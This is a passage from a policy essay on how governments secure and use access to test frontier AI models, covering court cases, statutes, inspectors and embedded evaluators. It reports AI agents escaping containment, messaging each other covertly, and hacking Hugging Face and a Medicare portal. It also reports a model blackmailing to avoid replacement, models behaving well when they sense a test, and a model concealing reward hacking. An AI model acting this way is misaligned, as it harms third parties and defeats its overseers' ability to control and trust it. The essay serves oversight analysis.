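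In September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation two to one. That designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which refers to "any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a product, and the majority held that the person need not intend harm. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the government showed that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The judges thought it reasonable to worry about a refusal during a military operation. The dissenting judge would have required malice under this law too.

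The Pentagon had skipped a procedure that the act requires before an exclusion. The court called this a harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). This is discouraging for anyone who wants to protect access with notice periods, because courts may excuse officials who ignore them when national security is at stake.

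Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

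Anthropic kept its testing agreement with CAISI, under which it shared unreleased models, while it was suing another part of the government. It had renegotiated the agreement's terms by May, two months after the designation.

Anthropic's agreement with CAISI survived because both sides still wanted it. Both want to know whether a model is dangerous, and testing doesn't require Anthropic to give up its limits on weapons and surveillance. A company that the Pentagon calls a security risk also has an unusually strong reason to let government experts inspect its products. This episode therefore doesn't show how well the agreement would hold if one side wanted to leave.

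The appeals court's ruling may also discourage labs from leaving "voluntary" testing programmes. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the decision invites more aggressive action against contractors the government dislikes. If a lab stopped submitting models for testing, officials might argue that an untested model is a supply-chain risk. No court has considered that argument, and it would mostly affect labs that sell to the Pentagon or its contractors.

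### How governments gave up their shares

The companies that governments rescued in 2008 and 2009 couldn't force out their new shareholder. The US and British governments each chose when to sell. The US Treasury sold its last AIG shares in December 2012 and its last GM shares a year later, losing over $10 billion on GM. Britain, which had owned up to 84% of Royal Bank of Scotland, now called NatWest, sold its final shares in May 2025, almost 17 years after the rescue.

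Rights that came with rescue money were easier to escape. Bank of America got out of the Treasury's limits on executive pay in December 2009 by repaying its $45 billion of aid. It could do this because the government's preferred stock was in effect a loan. An AI lab that accepted a government veto in exchange for cheap computing power or a loan might do the same once it could raise the money elsewhere.

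Some special rights expire by themselves. The British government's golden shares in the regional electricity companies of England and Wales ran out in 1995, and takeovers followed within months.

So ordinary shares are the hardest of these rights for the company to end. They are less secure if the government changes its mind. A new administration can sell the shares, or keep them but do nothing with them because it doesn't care about AI safety.

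A durable holding that carries no right to intervene gives the government very little leverage if its terms are passive, like Intel's. If the government can vote as it likes, it gains leverage when the company needs its shareholders' consent, for instance to a merger or a new charter, and could ask for a testing agreement in return. Such votes might be years apart, though, and a small stake would matter only if the result was close.

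NatWest is the better argument for durability, because the state's shareholding proved useful at short notice after officials had barely used it for 15 years. British ministers had promised to leave the bank's management alone and mostly did. In July 2023, when the state still owned about 39%, the chief executive, Alison Rose, admitted discussing the politician Nigel Farage's account with a journalist. The board backed her. Within hours Downing Street and the Treasury made their concerns known, and she resigned that night. Ministers might have complained about any big bank, but the board would have found it easier to ignore them if they hadn't represented the bank's largest shareholder.

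That is still a poor substitute for testing, because ministers may not be able to read about a dangerous ability in an unreleased model in the newspapers, the way they read about Rose's conversation.

### What makes access harder to withdraw

Most proposals for protecting government access try to stop developers from withdrawing. But US officials did most of the damage to access in the cases of Britain and CAISI, so any protection also has to bind governments.

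A statute can bind both the government and the developer. The American AI Security Act, which Reps. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give the NSA certain models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* says the agency would have 30 days to review a model and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before releasing the model, but could release it without waiting if the government missed its deadline.

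Letting developers release a model once the review deadline passes is fair to them, because they shouldn't have to wait forever for an understaffed agency. But it also makes the law easy for a hostile president to disable. If the president leaves the reviewers without enough staff to meet their deadlines, every model will be released unreviewed. Congress could make this harder by requiring the NSA to report each missed deadline and by giving the reviews their own budget.

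Passing such a law is the difficult part. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, but overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. Once passed, the law would also be hard to repeal, because a later president who disliked it would need majorities in both chambers, and usually 60 votes in the Senate.

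Published terms cost much less. De Zoete had to answer to a parliamentary committee, which is how the public knows that Britain missed Mythos 5.1. CAISI is so secretive that outsiders might not notice if a developer stopped sending its best models. A yearly list of the models CAISI had tested, and of the major ones it hadn't, would reveal no dangerous details and would embarrass whoever was responsible for the gaps.

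Notice periods would also help with developers. If OpenAI had wanted to leave its agreement in June 2026 and had owed six months' notice, it would still have had to submit both GPT-5.6 and Astra. A company that intends to stay loses nothing by accepting a notice period, so a refusal would be some evidence that it might leave. A developer in a hurry might ignore the notice period unless there were a penalty, such as losing government contracts. Neither the notice period nor the penalty would help Britain against a request from Washington unless the US government had signed too.

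Access can survive even where the law is weak if the government and the developer need each other. The Pentagon kept using Claude after calling Anthropic, its developer, a risk, and gave itself about six months to stop, presumably because it couldn't replace the model at once. Anthropic could afford to lose a $200 million contract, which is one reason the Pentagon couldn't get the terms it wanted. The two sides depend on each other more equally in testing, because the labs also benefit from what government testers find. A government that wants to keep its access should therefore pay its testers well and keep them in their jobs.

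## When does access give a government influence?

A government can have a secure right to test AI models and still have no influence over what companies do with them. Access works best when testers get it early, can examine the models in depth, and have enough staff to keep up with new releases. It also works best when bad results have consequences, so that companies aren't free to ignore them, and when testers are independent, so that companies have no good reason to think they are biased.

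### A model that OpenAI never meant to release

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve a test of their hacking ability. An agent is a model that carries out a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that an internal research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible. The 30-day period in EO 14409 is counted back from a model's release, so a review under the order would never have started for this model.

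The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had shown to US officials in June. Some of its agents joined the attack within days of its public release, running without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI's containment of its own tests failed, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that officials had also examined that containment.

OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and use an improvised message board. Agents that should have been isolated were leaving each other notes there.
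- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to a hacking test but decided not to stop the test, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.
- On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had taken control of an internal software server. It took the server offline, and resumed hacking tests two days later.
- On 8 July, agents found another way onto the internet. They broke into parts of Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

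OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

A duty to report incidents might have helped. With a 72-hour deadline like New York's, a report on the June alert would have reached officials by 30 June, 11 days before the break-in began. But the staff who saw no need to stop the test might not have reported the alert either. The problem on 5 July was harder to dismiss, and a report on it would have been due on 8 July.

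A right to inspect OpenAI's internal systems would probably have helped more. The leaders of incident response didn't realize in early July how much the agents were communicating, although other staff had seen the message board in May. An inspector who read the alerts and talked to both groups might have made the connection. OpenAI says the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so an inspector could also have asked why the tests had no similar guardrails. A government director on OpenAI's board would probably have heard nothing, because the managers closest to the problem didn't understand it.

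METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, so testing them just before release is inadequate. The Hugging Face attack is strong evidence for that view.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June, three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent was researching medical spending, and the portal had blocked its access to some information. After breaking in, the agent read internal files and created a small test file on the server. Australian ministers called the impact relatively minor, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

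The Australian government heard about OpenAI's Medicare breach on 10 September, 84 days after the incident. According to emails tabled in the Australian parliament and described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a search through "billions" of past agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

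An information right with a 72-hour deadline could have cut those 29 days to three. It would not have shortened the first 55 days, when OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agent had done. A right to test the model might have revealed its tendency to work around refusals, but only if testers had thought to give it a similar task.

A government that demands quick reports needs someone whose job is to read them. The Australian government also added to the delay itself. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office didn't hear about it for nine days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

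Earlier access is harder to use because there is far more to examine. No government could check billions of agent runs, and a half-trained model may behave quite differently by the time anyone uses it. Officials would have to concentrate on the largest training runs, models that a company's own staff use widely, and tests run with safeguards off.

They would still need time at the end. The blogger miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects the dates published by developers and testers. UK AISI got Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for eight days in April 2026. The 30 days in EO 14409 are generous by comparison.

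### What testers can see

Testers can have at least six kinds of access:

| Access | What testers can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions, as customers do | how the public version answers | abilities that safeguards block |
| Testing without safeguards | what the model can do if safeguards fail | why the model behaves as it does |
| Reading the model's written reasoning | its plans, and whether it suspects a test | anything it doesn't write down |
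| Studying its weights | knowledge and goals that questions don't bring out | how the company uses the model |
| Reading training records and logs | where a bad habit came from, and how often it has appeared | events that the company didn't record |
| Interviewing staff | worries and near misses that nobody wrote down | problems that staff don't know about or are afraid to mention |

Researchers at Anthropic have tested how much the deeper kinds of access matter. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. They then asked four teams to find what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden goal, while the fourth, which could only question the model, did not. One failure is weak evidence,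 but it is what one would expect, since a model that conceals a goal in conversation can't delete the records of its training.

UK AISI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes launched attacks nobody had asked for when it tested a version without classifiers. In September 2026, the institute reported on tests of a pre-release version in simulated networks, with OpenAI's classifiers for hacking switched off. In some runs, Astra tampered with software that other people would install, which is known as a supply-chain attack, and its targets were outside the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* puts the rate at 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that Astra also created fake identities in independent tests.

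OpenAI reported much better results for Astra. According to Socket, the company's launch announcement said that Astra went beyond its authorized target 0% of the time in one test, compared with 48% for Sol. OpenAI and UK AISI used different scenarios, so both sets of results may be accurate. But UK AISI found Astra nearly five times as likely as Sol to attack bystanders, and someone who had read only the announcement would have thought Astra was the better-behaved model.

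These figures are more relevant to a developer's internal use, where agents have sometimes run without classifiers. They don't describe what customers get, because the public version has its classifiers on.

Testing at this depth can be dangerous. UK AISI ran another hacking exercise with classifiers turned off and gave the agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Investigators later identified 19 events in which agents went outside the networks they had permission to attack. OpenAI says two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another lab's models. A government that demands models without safeguards has to contain them at least as well as developers do, and developers have often failed to contain their models.

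### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested. In 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional chance to blackmail an engineer who planned to replace it, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in about 55% of the cases it judged to be real and 6.5% of those it judged to be a test. Scale's *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That* describes a similar experiment in which Claude recognised a fictional company called "TechCorp" as part of a test and declined to take part. After the researchers made the emails more realistic, the model's reasoning no longer mentioned a test.

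The problem remains with newer models. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early Claude Opus 4.5, could tell tests from real use when asked. UK AISI could read the full reasoning of the Claude models but not of GPT-5, so it was less likely to notice if GPT-5 behaved well only because it suspected a test.

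OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable, partly because of the company's findings about the model's awareness of tests. Reading the model's reasoning may not solve this problem for long, and OpenAI says in its safety overview for Astra that auditors need methods that go beyond reading it.

The best answer is probably logs of what agents did while unaware of any observer. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. The two non-profits found that about 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 had attacked Hugging Face. METR (2026) says that OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts after the reviewers pointed out gaps, and that this broader set greatly strengthened the findings.

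But OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The warnings in May and June fell outside that week. A government with a right to records would want to choose the dates itself.

Deep access also can't make up for a badly designed test. UK AISI researchers complained in July 2025 that many tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers, relied on anecdotes and lacked control conditions, according to Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*. Extreme scenarios do show what a model is capable of, as defenders of the tests argue, but an official who restricts a model needs to know how likely the bad behaviour is outside the scenario.

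### Staff, money and secure rooms

CAISI's $10 million budget looks very small given how often developers release models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra between April and September 2026, or about one major model every two and a half months. If all five developers with CAISI agreements kept that pace, the centre would have about 25 models a year to test, with two under review at any time. Even if it spent its whole budget on testing them, it would have roughly $400,000 per model.

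UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's budget. The EU AI Office has 40 safety staff and was still building secure test environments in September. METR, which has no government powers, raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026. This is seven times CAISI's yearly budget, though the commitments may cover several years.

Governments can't easily hire outsiders to fill the gap. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several leading developers support, says few outside organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments. Even fewer have staff with security clearances and rooms where they can discuss classified information. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already do secure work for the Defense Department.

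Testers also need a great deal of computing power. Redwood says OpenAI gave its reviewers unusually high usage limits so they could analyse the transcripts quickly. A developer could hinder a review by keeping the normal limits, without openly refusing anything. Governments with their own computers would be less exposed to this, at least when they could get a copy of the model.

Small teams can still find serious flaws, so a government doesn't need hundreds of staff to discover that something is wrong. In the summer of 2026, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. But officials deciding on a release usually want to know that nothing is wrong, and a government needs far more people to say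 so with any confidence.

### What follows a bad result

A bad test result can lead to publication, a condition on the release, a delay or a ban, or to nothing that outsiders can check. Before GPT-5.5 came out in April 2026, UK AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the institute couldn't verify the final version, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim.

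UK AISI still had some influence in that case, because OpenAI presumably wouldn't have made the same fix without the finding. It would have had more if OpenAI had agreed in advance not to launch until the institute had retested the safeguards. The institute could then have checked the fix, though this might have delayed the launch by a few days.

Publishing a review can influence a developer even when the reviewer has no legal power over it. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version to reflect METR's updated review. But a company may be less willing to delay a release, which would lose it revenue, than to correct a document.

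Governments have imposed tougher consequences, such as the export order against Anthropic, but these have rarely been the planned result of a test. The biggest interruptions at OpenAI in 2026 followed the Hugging Face attack. The company stopped all work with the research model responsible and says it restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. No government appears to have ordered either step. In November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing 80 incidents as evidence of a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

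Harsh consequences can also reduce what a government learns. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching its own records, and a company that expects a lawsuit over every incident has less reason to search. Regulators can reduce this problem by punishing concealed incidents much more severely than reported ones. They probably shouldn't promise to forgive all reported incidents, because a company could keep having them without penalty.

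### What bank examiners do and miss

Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station permanently in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. American bank examiners are a good model of strong access. They can demand a bank's records by law, they see the business throughout the year, and their agencies can fine a bank, restrict its business or remove its managers. Their findings are mostly confidential, whereas METR can publish but can't order a company to do anything.

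Even with those powers, examiners have missed or mishandled serious problems. About 65 federal examiners worked on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when traders in its London office lost roughly $6.2 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left important information out of its reports and that its regulator had failed to follow up when the traders repeatedly broke their risk limits.

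Supervisors found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in March 2023. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. The Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that its supervisors had been too slow to make the bank act. An AI regulator would have much less time, because a lab can train and release a new model before officials have finished writing to it about the last one.

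Examiners can also grow too close to the institution they examine. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York assigned Carmen Segarra to examine Goldman Sachs, then dismissed her in 2012. She sued, saying her superiors had pressed her to soften a finding about Goldman's conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied this, and the courts dismissed her case on legal grounds without deciding who was right. Rotating inspectors between AI labs would reduce this risk, although each new inspector would need months to learn how a lab works.

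These failures suggest that AI labs could outmanoeuvre six outsiders if they wanted to. Resident inspection may still be useful, because nobody can count the bank losses that examiners prevented.

### Who checks the NSA?

The Federation of American Scientists argues that no outside expert can catch mistakes, because the NSA's director both sets the standard under EO 14409 and applies it. If a faulty task in the benchmark made an ordinary model look like an expert hacker, the developer couldn't spot the error because it can't see the benchmark, and the office that judges the model would have little reason to doubt its own test.

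The federation wants the research centres to assess the standards and government agencies to keep the final decision. It accepts that this would take extra time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The centres don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The proposal would therefore protect better against pressure from developers than against pressure from the department.

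The order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, which leaves more room for favouritism. One bank could get a strong model weeks before its rivals. The federation proposes that NIST publish criteria based on what a partner does. A water utility could then see whether it qualified, and would have grounds to complain if officials passed it over for a company with better political connections.

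Developers such as Anthropic, which asked for a transparent process after the June export order, have a similar reason to want published rules. A company that knows the criteria can build the right safeguards before the review, which is easier for everyone than arguing two days before launch. It can also tell whether officials are treating it more harshly than a competitor.

The NSA could publish the kinds of ability it looks for, the deadlines and the name of the official who decides, but keep its hacking tasks secret. This would address the best objection to a public test, which is that it is easy to game. If the tasks were public, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign governments would learn what worries American officials most.

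Appeals are harder to design, because a slow appeal is useless to the developer and an automatic right to release the model in the meantime would defeat the purpose of the restriction. A small panel with security clearances could hear both sides within a few days. The government would keep its restriction in place until the panel decided, but would have to lift it if the panel missed its deadline.

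Any deep review also creates a risk of leaks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Developers worry that evaluators might take secrets to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. One measure under discussion was having lab employees watch the evaluators work, which would protect secrets but might discourage staff from speaking freely.

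### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company and let them publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match him, with "employee level" access. Reuters' sources said that as of 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications, but that Anthropic had become more flexible by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that this account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions.

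Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to the pledge. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees got company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to a redaction. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest access level, such as SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish.

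OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will study whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Transluce will examine OpenAI's own tests of how its models behave.
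- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Both companies' programmes are much better timed than a review before release, because the evaluators can examine models during training and internal use. METR's six evaluators could in principle have spotted something like the message board in May. But OpenAI's pilots are short enough that a dangerous training run could begin after the evaluators have left. Apollo will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a stay of six weeks.

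The evaluators at OpenAI also have much less access than an employee does. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out to NPR that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the two can discuss anything of substance. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that no standards yet exist for this kind of work.

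Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI’s quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), but OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, other employees will probably be more careful about what they say to Apollo.

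Outside evaluators have limited capacity at both companies. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents they receive. OpenAI's narrower assignments may suit small teams better, but they leave more of the company unexamined. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

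The evaluators can't stop a training run or a release, so they have to rely on persuasion and publication. Apollo's publication terms are fairly good, because OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't ask it to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and that restriction would cover a model like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

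Both companies choose their own evaluators, and the independence of some is questionable. Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* cites an open letter from evaluators saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. METR looks more independent, but it disclosed that it needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal staff to publish its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

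The published terms of these arrangements give no government its own access. Officials can read METR's report on Anthropic when everyone else does, with the same redactions. A government could ask for the full reports, and for a same-day call if an evaluator sees an immediate danger. Officials would then get timely information from inside a lab without first building a large inspectorate. But some employees who would talk to a non-profit might stay quiet if they thought their comments would be passed to the officials who decide on export controls and defence contracts.
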